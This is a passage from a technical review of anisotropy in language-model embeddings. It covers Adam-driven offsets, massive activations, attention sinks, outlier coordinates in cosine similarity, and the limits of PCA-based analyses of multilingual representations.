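The isotropy score in these experiments mainly measures the offset. The score is the smallest value of Z(a) = Σᵢ exp(eᵢ·a) over a set of directions a, divided by the largest. If the embeddings spread evenly around a mean μ, Z along μ is about exp(‖μ‖) times its value in a perpendicular direction, so the score is about exp(−‖μ‖). This formula comes within 0.03 of the score in all nine settings for which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk list both the score and ‖μ‖ under standard Adam. The improvement that Yu and colleagues obtained by freezing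 rare tokens is therefore probably a reduction in the offset, and is little evidence about the spectrum.

### How Adam keeps the updates from cancelling

The pushes alone do not explain why the mean moves, because the pull on the true token balances them. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the imbalance to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models:

1. The gradients of all the output embeddings sum to (Σᵢ pᵢ − 1)h. The probabilities sum to 1, so this is zero.
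2. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. The updates therefore also sum to zero, and the mean embedding stays where it started.
3. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, called the second moment, and divides the update by its square root.
4. A rare token has a smaller second moment, because its gradients are usually tiny. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found the second moment to be roughly proportional to token frequency, so a token 100 times rarer takes steps about 10 times larger relative to its gradient.
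5. Once the updates have different scales, they no longer sum to zero, and the mean moves.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the effect. In this example, the learning rate is 1 and one token is 100 times rarer than the other two.

| Token | Probability | Update, gradient descent | Relative step size, Adam | Update, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 0.5 | +0.5h | 1 | +0.5h |
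| Other common token | 0.4 | −0.4h | 1 | −0.4h |
| Rare token | 0.1 | −0.1h | 10 | −1.0h |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | | −0.9h |

The algebra shows that the mean can move, but the movements might not add up over training, because Adam also enlarges a rare token's step towards h when that token is the true one. In paired training runs, the length of the mean embedding was 63% to 82% of the average embedding length under standard Adam, compared with at most 3% under Coupled Adam, a variant that gives all token embeddings the same second moment. For the smallest model, the figure under standard Adam was 67% after training on 5 billion tokens and 82% after 20 billion, so the offset does accumulate.

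Adam's unequal scaling and the pushes on rare tokens are therefore parts of one explanation. Under plain gradient descent, a rare embedding can still drift away from the hidden states, but the other embeddings move the opposite way and keep the mean fixed. The drift would separate rare tokens from common ones along that direction, affecting the spectrum rather than the mean.

An offset shared by all output embeddings has no effect on the model's predictions. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that subtracting the mean embedding μ from every output embedding lowers every logit by the same amount, μ·h, which the softmax cancels. The offset can still make training unstable, because large logits cause rounding errors. In a finished model with weight tying, subtracting the mean can change the predictions, because the same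 table feeds the first layer.

The choice of Adam affects geometry, and so does the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports that weaker weight decay substantially lowers effective rank but has an inconsistent effect on performance.

### Massive activations

The largest PC1 shares occur in hidden layers, not in the token-embedding table. In many models, leaving out a few very long vectors removes the dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one sufficiently long vector always creates such a direction.

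Let X be a matrix with one row for each token of a text, and let x₀ be the row with the massive activation. Three quantities enter the theorem:

- M is the squared length of x₀.
- R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows.
- α is the fraction of R that lies along the direction of x₀. It is 0 if the other vectors are all at right angles to x₀ and 1 if they are all parallel to it.

By the theorem, the largest singular value σ₁ of X satisfies σ₁² ≥ M + αR. This holds because σ₁² is the maximum, over all directions, of the sum of the rows' squared projections, and that sum is M + αR in the direction of x₀. Since the squared singular values sum to M + R, the leading direction accounts for at least (M + αR) / (M + R) of the total.

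If the first vector in a 100-token text has length 1,000 and each of the other 99 has length about 17 (squared length 300), then M = 1,000,000 and R = 29,700. Even if α = 0, the leading direction holds at least 1,000,000 / 1,029,700 = 97.1% of the total. A second result in the same paper limits the entropy of the shares to at most 0.26 in this example, so the effective rank is at most 1.3 out of a possible 100. If the first vector were as short as the others and α were 0.01, the theorem would guarantee a share of only 2%.

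The theorem applies to uncentred vectors, so a high share can also come from a common offset. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, αR was small compared with M in the affected layers, so the high share came from the long vector. Subtracting the mean then makes little difference. In the example with α = 0, it reduces the total along x₀ from 1,000,000 to 990,000.

Massive activations therefore explain an uneven spectrum. They also explain outlier coordinates, because the extreme values are in only a few entries of the vector. But they do not by themselves give ordinary tokens a common offset.

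Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the effect by preventing a massive activation from forming. In LLaMA3 8B, the MLP of the first layer writes it into the vector of the beginning-of-text token. They removed only that MLP's output for this token. The token's vector, normally at least 100 times as long as the others, then stayed at most twice as long. Entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and removing a single stage restored only part of the entropy.

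The absolute entropy values are hard to interpret because the paper gives them in bits but labels its plots "normalized entropy". A value of 0.5 would mean an effective rank of 1.4 if it is in bits, or about 32 for a 1,000-token text if it is a fraction of the maximum. The difference between the two runs is large under either reading.

In Gemma 7B, all token vectors start out long, and the early layers create the imbalance by shortening every vector except the first, rather than by lengthening one. The theorem still applies, because the share depends only on the ratio of M to R.

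### What an attention sink does

In the same LLaMA3 experiment, the ablation eliminated attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention from many heads although it carries little information about the text. An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can see, then uses those weights to sum the tokens' value vectors, which hold the content it copies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention on average. Normally 85% to 100% of heads in the affected layers of LLaMA3 8B met this threshold, and after the ablation none did.

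Attention sinks let a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. The head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot ignore every token, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that this limits mixing in the middle layers, where repeated averaging over tokens could otherwise make their vectors too similar. The strength of the sinks in these layers varies from prompt to prompt, so these heads are not always inactive.

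Massive activations probably help attention sinks form by giving heads a stable target. A few coordinates dominate the vector, so after normalisation it points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The link between massive activations and sinks is less certain than their link to the spectrum. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only at 0.58 with changes in the share of heads that had a sink. In some models, sinks persisted after ablation removed the dominant direction. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned way to withhold attention from all tokens, yet it still has massive activations and sinks at the first token, so they may do more than prevent unwanted mixing.

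### Self-attention

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that attention itself favours a common offset. They first tested whether rare tokens could be the whole explanation. If they were, models that read characters or bytes should have lower average cosines, because they have few rare symbols. Every such model they tested had clearly raised cosines in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest. In speech transformers, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, had low average cosines.

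These comparisons show that word frequency is not the only cause of high cosines, but they do not show that attention always produces them, because two of the image transformers, ViT and MiT, also had low values. Machina and Mercer offer the large Pythia models as another counterexample, although their result is for the last layer.

To investigate the mechanism, Godey and colleagues added the same vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer. The longer this vector was, the more each head concentrated its attention on a few tokens. The outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. They then examined checkpoints from a BERT model's training. Attention weights depend on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. During training, the average query and average key in most heads came to lie along the same line, while attention became more concentrated.

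Alignment between the average query and the average key cannot by itself cause this concentration. Each key kⱼ is the average key k̄ plus a deviation dⱼ, so a query q gives token j the score q·k̄ + q·dⱼ. The term q·k̄ is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. A large average query can sharpen attention only if the keys also differ from one another along its direction. The trained model may meet this condition, but the alignment doesn't show that it does. Godey and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they do not rule out that sharp attention could develop without anisotropy.

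They also conclude that anisotropy does not always come from an offset, because in some speech models the average cosine did not track the length of the mean vector across layers. This does not follow when anisotropy is measured by cosine. The average cosine of random pairs equals the squared length of the mean after every vector is scaled to length 1, so a high value always reflects a shared direction. The length of the unscaled mean also depends on vector lengths in each layer, which could hide the relationship.

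### Frequency, curvature and gradients

Bernas and colleagues propose that anisotropy reflects the shape of language data and the way training responds to it. They assume that embeddings within a small neighbourhood lie close to a smooth curved surface, which looks flat near any point. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the curve takes a point 0.1 in the tangent direction but only 0.005 away from the tangent line. Moving 0.5 along the curve takes it 0.48 in the tangent direction and 0.12 away from the line. Embeddings close to their centre therefore vary almost entirely along the tangent directions.

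In some models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stay closer to their mean positions during training. Bernas and colleagues treated a token's embeddings at successive training checkpoints as samples and measured their average distance from the token's mean position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with log token frequency. The pattern was weak or absent in two encoders, with correlations of about −0.2 in EuroBERT-210M and +0.1 in EuroBERT-610M.

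The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and the matrix's input activations. If those activations vary mostly along tangent directions, the gradient will mostly strengthen the weights for those directions. Later activations then depend on them even more, which could reinforce the imbalance. This would explain an uneven spectrum but not a common offset, since the argument starts from centred activations. It also doesn't predict that a single direction will hold nearly all the variance.

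Bernas and colleagues tested the argument in ten models by applying principal component analysis to activations from early in training and using the leading components as stand-ins for the tangent directions. Early in training, the gradient was often at least ten times as strong per dimension along these components as along an equal number of orthogonal directions. This ratio fell later in training, for example from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer of EuroBERT-610M.

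Part of this result follows from the method. The gradient is built from activations, so it tends to be larger along the directions in which activations vary most, even if the error signals are random. The comparison directions had lower variance by construction. A high ratio therefore supports the idea that gradients follow existing high-variance directions, but it is only weak evidence about whether curvature or word frequency created them. Comparing the observed gradients with ones computed from shuffled error signals would show how much of the ratio comes from activation variance alone.

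Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that token embeddings often do not fit a single smooth surface, so they assume smoothness only within small neighbourhoods. Their approximations hold only at short distances from a centre and therefore suit frequent tokens best. They did not test whether changing the training would remove the anisotropy.

### Finding the cause in a given model

The checks below start from a model's own vectors. Only the one for curvature requires training checkpoints.

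| Proposed cause | What it would explain | Check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens and Adam | Common offset in the output table | Compare the length of the mean with the average embedding length; if the input table is separate, look for a smaller offset there | Interventions: frozen rare embeddings, changed optimiser |
| Massive activations | Uneven spectrum and outlier coordinates in hidden layers | Remove the longest vectors and recompute the PC1 share; then block the MLP output that creates them | A theorem and ablations |
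| Self-attention | Common offset in hidden layers | Subtract the mean from a head's queries and see whether its attention becomes less concentrated | Correlation in trained models; one intervention on an untrained layer |
| Curvature and gradients | Uneven spectrum | Compare early gradients along the leading components with gradients from shuffled error signals | Correlation |

The least understood case is a large offset in the hidden layers without a dominant direction, as in OPT-6.7B. Massive activations don't explain this offset, since they would have produced a dominant direction, and the experiments on rare tokens and Adam concern the embedding table rather than the hidden layers. Self-attention is still a possible cause, but testing this would require changing attention during training and checking whether the offset still forms.

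## Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the usual way to judge whether two embeddings represent similar things. An offset shared by all the embeddings raises all the scores but mostly preserves their order, whereas a high-variance direction can also change the order. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but not the high-variance direction, and it can make that direction's effect on the scores worse.

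### Splitting the score into coordinates

The cosine of two embeddings x and y is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = x₁y₁ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) + … + x_d y_d / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Each coordinate contributes one term to the cosine similarity: the product of its values in the two embeddings, divided by the product of the embeddings' norms. A coordinate whose values are 10 times as large as another's in both embeddings therefore contributes 100 times as much.

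Suppose all embeddings share a value c on one coordinate, and their other coordinates always have squared length r². If s is the cosine computed from the other coordinates alone, the full cosine is (c² + r²s) / (c² + r²). When c² is 99 times r², all scores fall between 0.98 and 1, but they still rise with s, so the ranking of pairs is unchanged. If the lengths vary, a large shared value makes cosine rank pairs roughly by the distance between their other coordinates instead of by the angle.

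A high-variance axis behaves differently, as three pairs from the toy data show. This axis has mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and the value on the low-variance axis is 0 in all three pairs. Standardizing means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Loud values | Concept values | Cosine | After centring | After standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | +1 and +1 | 0.9997 | −0.98 | −0.11 |
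| 40 and 35 | +1 and −1 | 0.9986 | 0.96 | −0.22 |
| 30 and 30 | +1 and −1 | 0.9978 | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the loud axis contributes 900/901 to the original cosine and the concept axis contributes −1/901, so two embeddings with opposite concepts score 0.998. After centring, the score depends mostly on whether the two loud values lie on the same side of the mean, so the pair that shares a concept scores −0.98 and one of the pairs with opposite concepts scores 0.96. The last row is an exception only because both of its loud values equal the mean.

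Centring made the ranking worse here because the high-variance axis is parallel to the offset. Before centring, moving an embedding along that axis mainly changes its length, which cosine ignores. After centring, the same movement can reverse the embedding's direction. This can matter in real models too, since the first principal component and the mean vector are almost parallel in a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B.

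After standardizing, the pair with a shared concept is once more the most similar, though only narrowly. Standardizing also multiplies the axis with almost no variance by 100, which gives pure noise as much weight as the concept.

### The 2021 study of outlier coordinates

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel used this decomposition to find which coordinates determine cosine in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model has 12 layers with 768 coordinates each. They averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs drawn from 85,000 Wikipedia tokens. Then they deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the original ones. The squared correlation, r², is near 1 if the deleted coordinates had little effect on which pairs looked similar, and near 0 if they largely determined it.

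The table shows the final layer of each model, with two sets of static word vectors for comparison.

| Embeddings | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 69% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 97% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
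| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A coordinate can contribute much of the average cosine similarity without having much effect on how pairs rank. GPT-2's top coordinate contributes 76% of the average, but cosines computed without it still correlate with the original ones at r² = 0.82, so it mostly adds a similar amount to every pair. Deleting the next two coordinates as well lowers r² to 0.23. In XLNet, a single coordinate contributes much of the average and also largely determines the ranking, and cosines computed without it have almost no relation to the original ones. Euclidean distance in XLNet's late layers depended just as heavily on a single coordinate.

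The dominant coordinates take unusual values at the first token of a text and at full stops. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere. A researcher who compares words by cosine similarity may therefore be measuring position and punctuation.

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity affect the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing these coordinates barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Such a mismatch is possible because coordinates with large values can dominate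 cosine similarity even when the model multiplies them by small learned weights.

Outlier coordinates can still be useful. Zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate, though not in proportion to its share of the cosine. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that outlier coordinates help language models by favouring frequent tokens.

The last experiment compared cosines with human judgements on 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardizing raised agreement with the human ratings in every layer except BERT's early layers. Subtracting only the mean helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates have very high variance. Comparing the ranks of the vectors' entries instead of their values helped in every layer, though often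 less than standardizing.

Without these corrections, agreement with human judgments fell sharply in the final layers, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that those layers lose word meaning. After standardization, agreement in the final layers was about as high as in the middle ones, so the apparent loss came largely from the similarity measure.

### How far newer models repeat the pattern

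These four models date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones vary widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure probably excludes the first token, where Llama models have their massive activations. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosine similarities of about 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model, but 0.8 in a Pythia model.

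Averaging over tokens can bring the problem back even where most tokens look normal. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged all the token vectors for each word or phrase in Qwen2 and Phi-3. Almost any two averages, including those of random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000, and the paper had to leave out the first position to get usable scores. For example, if one of 10 token vectors has length 1,000 in a fixed direction and the other nine have random directions and a squared length of 300 each, two such averages have a cosine of about 10,000 / 10,027 = 0.997.

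### One coordinate in multilingual retrieval

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, studied a task in which only the ranking of the cosine scores matters. For each sentence in one of 36 languages, they looked for its English translation among about 1,000 candidates by picking the one with the highest cosine. They used averaged token vectors from layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual model.

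Random sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of it. Yet setting that coordinate to zero raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.0%, probably because coordinate 588 is mostly an offset, with a mean of −15.2, and so raises the scores of right and wrong candidates by similar amounts.

Zeroing 18 large coordinates raised accuracy to 60.1%. Whitening, which also removes correlations between coordinates, raised it to 70.0%. Hämmerl and colleagues chose the 18 coordinates by their size on the test sentences, but zeroing the same coordinates also raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 59.1 to 64.4 on a second retrieval dataset.

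A version of XLM-R fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings reached 85.2% retrieval accuracy with no correction. Uneven variance therefore explains only part of XLM-R's poor retrieval. In plots of its embeddings, Arabic and Bengali sentences lay almost entirely apart from their English translations, which is a problem of alignment between languages. Whitening the fine-tuned model's embeddings raised retrieval accuracy by two points but slightly lowered agreement with human similarity ratings on all four test sets.

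### Nineteen measures on nineteen encoders

A researcher can replace cosine instead of correcting the embeddings. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten of the encoders were sentence embedders trained so that cosine reflects meaning, and nine were plain language models. Parupudi used seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment, and scored each measure by the rank correlation between its similarities and the labels.

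Parupudi divided the encoders by the share of total variance in their highest-variance coordinate. Cosine similarity scored an average of 0.324 in the nine encoders where this share exceeded 1% and 0.602 in the other ten. The table shows how these scores changed with some of the other measures.

| Measure | How it compares two vectors | Top coordinate above 1% | Top coordinate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
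| Rank correlation | Correlates the ranks of their entries | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra | Adds up \|xᵢ − yᵢ\| / (\|xᵢ\| + \|yᵢ\|) | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Manhattan (L1) | Adds up \|xᵢ − yᵢ\| | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean | Adds up (xᵢ − yᵢ)² and takes the root | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | Adds up xᵢyᵢ | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The measures that outperform cosine similarity all limit the influence of a single coordinate. Suppose two vectors differ by 100 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the other 767. The large difference makes up 93% of the squared Euclidean distance but only 12% of the Manhattan distance. Each coordinate adds at most 1 to the Canberra distance. A rank correlation uses only the order of the entries, so it doesn't matter how far the largest entry exceeds the rest.

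The best alternative's gain over cosine had a correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of the variance, but only 0.69 with the average cosine between random pairs. The first correlation is still 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. E5-large has an average cosine of 0.70 but only 0.2% of its variance in the top coordinate, and no other measure improves noticeably on cosine for it. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average cosine, 0.57, but its top coordinate holds 15% of the variance, and the best alternative gains 0.067.

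An encoder's spectrum is a more reliable guide to whether cosine similarity suits it than how it was trained. E5-Mistral was trained for cosine, but its variance is concentrated in a few directions, and other measures do better on it. Cosine works best for multilingual BERT, even though that model was not trained for it.

To test whether concentrated variance was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten leading principal components from the nine encoders that had it. Cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's lead over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that lead by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those components carried useful information.

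These figures also suggest that correcting the embeddings works better than replacing cosine with another measure. The best alternative averaged about 0.38 on the uncorrected embeddings, while cosine averaged 0.417 after the removal. The comparison did not include standardizing.

### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on how the variance is spread after removing any massive tokens that the analysis doesn't need.

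1. **No coordinate or principal component dominates.** Use cosine. Subtract the mean first if the size of the score matters, for example when setting a threshold.
2. **A few coordinates dominate.** Standardize, then use cosine. Without a sample of embeddings from which to estimate means and standard deviations, use a rank correlation, which needs only the two vectors.
3. **PC1 dominates but no single coordinate does.** Remove the leading components, then use cosine. Standardizing may do nothing here, because a dominant direction that runs diagonally can give every coordinate the same variance. Rank and L1 measures also lose their advantage.

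The 1% cutoff for the top coordinate is only a rough guide. It separates BERT (1.5%) from multilingual BERT (0.5%), although both have a participation ratio of about 50 out of 768. It also doesn't work for vectors with fewer than 100 coordinates, because their top coordinate always exceeds 1%.

Standardizing tends to help less when the embeddings are less anisotropic. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system for searching audio by text. When the text embeddings had an average cosine of 0.946, standardizing them raised the share of searches with the right result in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. With an input format that lowered the average cosine to between 0.61 and 0.64, standardizing raised that share from 59.3% to 62.6%.

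Any similarity score should be compared with scores for unrelated pairs. For centred embeddings, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore almost three standard deviations from zero if the ratio is 768, but less than one if it is 50. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) studies the vectors that successive layers add to Llama's residual stream. It reports a standard deviation of 0.033 for unrelated tokens, about twice what evenly spread vectors would give, so its cutoff of −0.1 was three standard deviations from the mean instead of more than six.

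High cosines between concept directions also need a baseline. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model separately for each half of a group of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60, so a cosine of 0.60 was no evidence that two directions represented the same emotion.

Standardizing fails when the high-variance coordinates carry the information of interest. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how much of the variance in hidden activations depends on which token the model is reading. Standardizing raised this fraction from 0.40 to 0.90 at GPT-2's input, but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.32 in an early layer of Gemma-2, where the high-variance coordinates distinguish between tokens. Since this can't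 be determined from the spectrum alone, cosine similarity is worth testing with and without standardizing, on a few hundred pairs of known similarity, before relying on either version.

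## Looking for concepts in the highest-variance directions

Researchers often look for concepts by plotting embeddings along their leading principal components, or by keeping only those components. This works only when the concept is one of the main sources of variance in the data, as truth is in some sets of simple factual statements. In several recent multilingual models, by contrast, the top two components account for 98% of the variance in the middle layers but contain almost no information about a token's language, which a probe can read almost perfectly from the remaining directions.

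### What principal component analysis keeps

Researchers use the leading components mostly for practical reasons. Nobody can plot 4,096 coordinates, and the subspace spanned by the first k components reconstructs the centred embeddings with the smallest squared error of any k-dimensional subspace. Some methods also work only in a small number of dimensions. For example, the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from 10,000 tokens.

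Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a particular concept is preserved. In the toy data, a rule that keeps 98% of the variance keeps only the highest-variance axis and discards the concept. A 99% threshold would include the concept, but only because the toy data have so few directions. If we add 1,000 independent directions, each with variance 1.3 and unrelated to the concept, the total variance becomes 1,401, the concept axis ranks 1,002nd, and the threshold must exceed 99.9% to include it. PC1 holds only 7% of the variance in this larger data set, so principal component analysis can miss a concept even without a dominant direction.

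A short formula shows when a concept will reach the leading components. Let a fraction p of the embeddings belong to one class, let the class means lie a distance D apart along some direction, and let each class have variance w along it. The total variance along that direction is

w + p(1 − p)D²

How well the classes separate depends on D/√w, but the direction's rank depends on its total variance relative to that of other directions, and therefore also on how common the concept is. In the toy data, the gap between the classes contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 to the variance. If only 1% of the embeddings belonged to one class, the gap would contribute about 0.04, even though the classes would be just as far apart. A plot of a balanced data set built around one concept therefore makes the concept look more prominent than it is in ordinary text.

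### Language identity in 21 models

The multilingual study by Holmström and colleagues includes a direct test of what the leading components leave out. They ran 1,012 sentences, each translated into ten languages, through their 21 models. At every layer, they trained logistic-regression probes to identify a token's language from three versions of its embedding:

- the full vector
- its projection onto the leading components, using as many as it takes to reach 98% of the variance and at least two
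- the remainder, which contains all the other components

Chance accuracy was 10%. Probes on the full vector were at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B and every BLOOM model with at least 1.1 billion parameters, probes on the leading components fell to about chance, while probes on the remainder reached 96% to 99%. This happened in layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B and layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B. In the smallest BLOOM model, accuracy on the leading components never fell below 77%.

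OPT and XGLM did not show this failure. At every layer, the leading components did as well as the full vector, and the remainder did poorly. These models also have high average cosine similarities, so a common offset does not cause the failure. It occurs where one or two directions account for nearly all the variance.

Holmström and colleagues describe language identity as "relocated" to the remainder. The probe results are also consistent with a simpler account, in which the language directions stay where they are and the cutoff moves. Suppose the total variance is 100, of which 5 lies along directions that distinguish languages. If a new direction with variance 9,900 appears, the language directions' share falls from 5% to 0.05%. A 98% rule that used to include them now excludes them, although they have not changed.

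Massive activations probably produce that new direction. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base disappears when the few tokens with the longest vectors are removed. Two components could hardly explain 98% of the variance in nearby layers unless the multilingual sample included such tokens. The leading components would then mainly separate a few very long vectors from the rest, and ordinary tokens from all ten languages would land in almost the same place. Repeating the analysis without the long vectors would test this.

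The probe comparison would be stronger with a control for the number of dimensions. In the affected layers, the leading subspace has two dimensions and the remainder has hundreds or thousands, so the probe trained on the remainder has many more features to use. A probe trained on two directions drawn at random from the remainder would show how much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions alone.

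### How a clustering score mistakes missing information for sharing

The choice of components matters because one published measure of how far languages share representations depends on it. Shani and Basirat (2025) developed the measure in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, and Holmström and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. Project the tokens onto the components that hold 98% of the variance.
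2. Fit one Gaussian distribution to the tokens of each language.
3. For each token, check whether the Gaussian of some other language gives it a higher probability than the Gaussian of its own.
4. Report the fraction of tokens for which this happens.

The fraction is the error rate of a classifier that assigns each token to its most probable language. A high fraction is meant to show that the languages overlap, but it can also occur because the projection removes information about language. If the projection removes all of that information, the classifier guesses among ten languages and is wrong 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B scores 0.90 and SmolLM3-3B scores 0.89, so their apparently strong sharing is about what the method would give if the two leading components contained no language information.

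The opposite error occurs when the variance is spread out. XGLM-4.5B takes 1,702 components to reach 98% of the variance, and its score is 0.03, the same as that of OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English text. In 1,702 dimensions, each Gaussian has about 1.4 million covariance entries estimated from 10,000 tokens, and the method then scores those same tokens. A classifier with that many parameters will correctly classify most of the tokens it was fitted to, whether or not the languages overlap. The score thus depends largely on how many components the first step keeps.

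Three other scores in the study avoid that step:

- **Interlingual local overlap (ILO)** looks at each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine in the full space. It combines the share of tokens with at least three other languages among those neighbours and the share of other languages that appear in any neighbour list.
- **Average neuron correlation (ANC)** takes one coordinate at a time and correlates its values on the same sentences in two languages, then averages the absolute correlations over coordinates.
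- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** measures whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in the other.

| Model | Clustering score | ILO | ANC | CKA | Transfer score | Components for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
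| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 2 |

The transfer score measures how well a model applies what it learned in English to other languages. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks, including reading comprehension and topic classification, and averaged its results in the other languages. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with the transfer score was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for the clustering score and 0.14 for CKA.

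Only ILO also predicted transfer within model families (permutation test, p = 0.014). The same test gave p = 0.40 for ANC, so ANC's high correlation mostly reflects differences between families. But among the five XGLM models, ILO's correlation with transfer was −0.10. Leaving out the OPT models, which had little multilingual training, lowered the overall correlation to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC.

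The study attributes CKA's poor performance to the common direction that all embeddings share, but this doesn't fit the version of CKA used, which subtracts the mean first. In some of the models, a dominant component is a more plausible cause, because CKA weights each pair of components by the variance they hold. When the first principal component holds nearly all the variance in both languages, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the sentences' positions along the two first components. ANC weights every coordinate equally regardless of its variance, and centring changes ILO by at most 0.010 in any model.

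### Strong anisotropy alongside good transfer

The models with the most concentrated variance were also the best at transfer. Two components are enough to reach 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, which have transfer scores of 0.67 and 0.65. XGLM-4.5B, whose variance is spread over more than a thousand directions, scores 0.55. This suggests that the clustering score correlates with transfer because it is high in models with a dominant direction, and those models happen to transfer well.

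Average cosine gives a different ranking. OPT-6.7B has the same average cosine as Qwen3-8B but the lowest transfer score in the table. The finding that anisotropic models transfer best therefore applies to anisotropy in the spectrum, not to anisotropy from the offset.

The comparison between Qwen3 and OPT also doesn't show that a dominant direction helps, because the training data alone could account for the difference. Qwen3 learned from about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, while OPT learned from 180 billion, mostly in English. The comparison does show that concentrated variance doesn't prevent a model from sharing information across languages. A researcher who sees a PC1 share of 99% can conclude that PCA is a poor tool for that layer, but not that the model's representations are poor.

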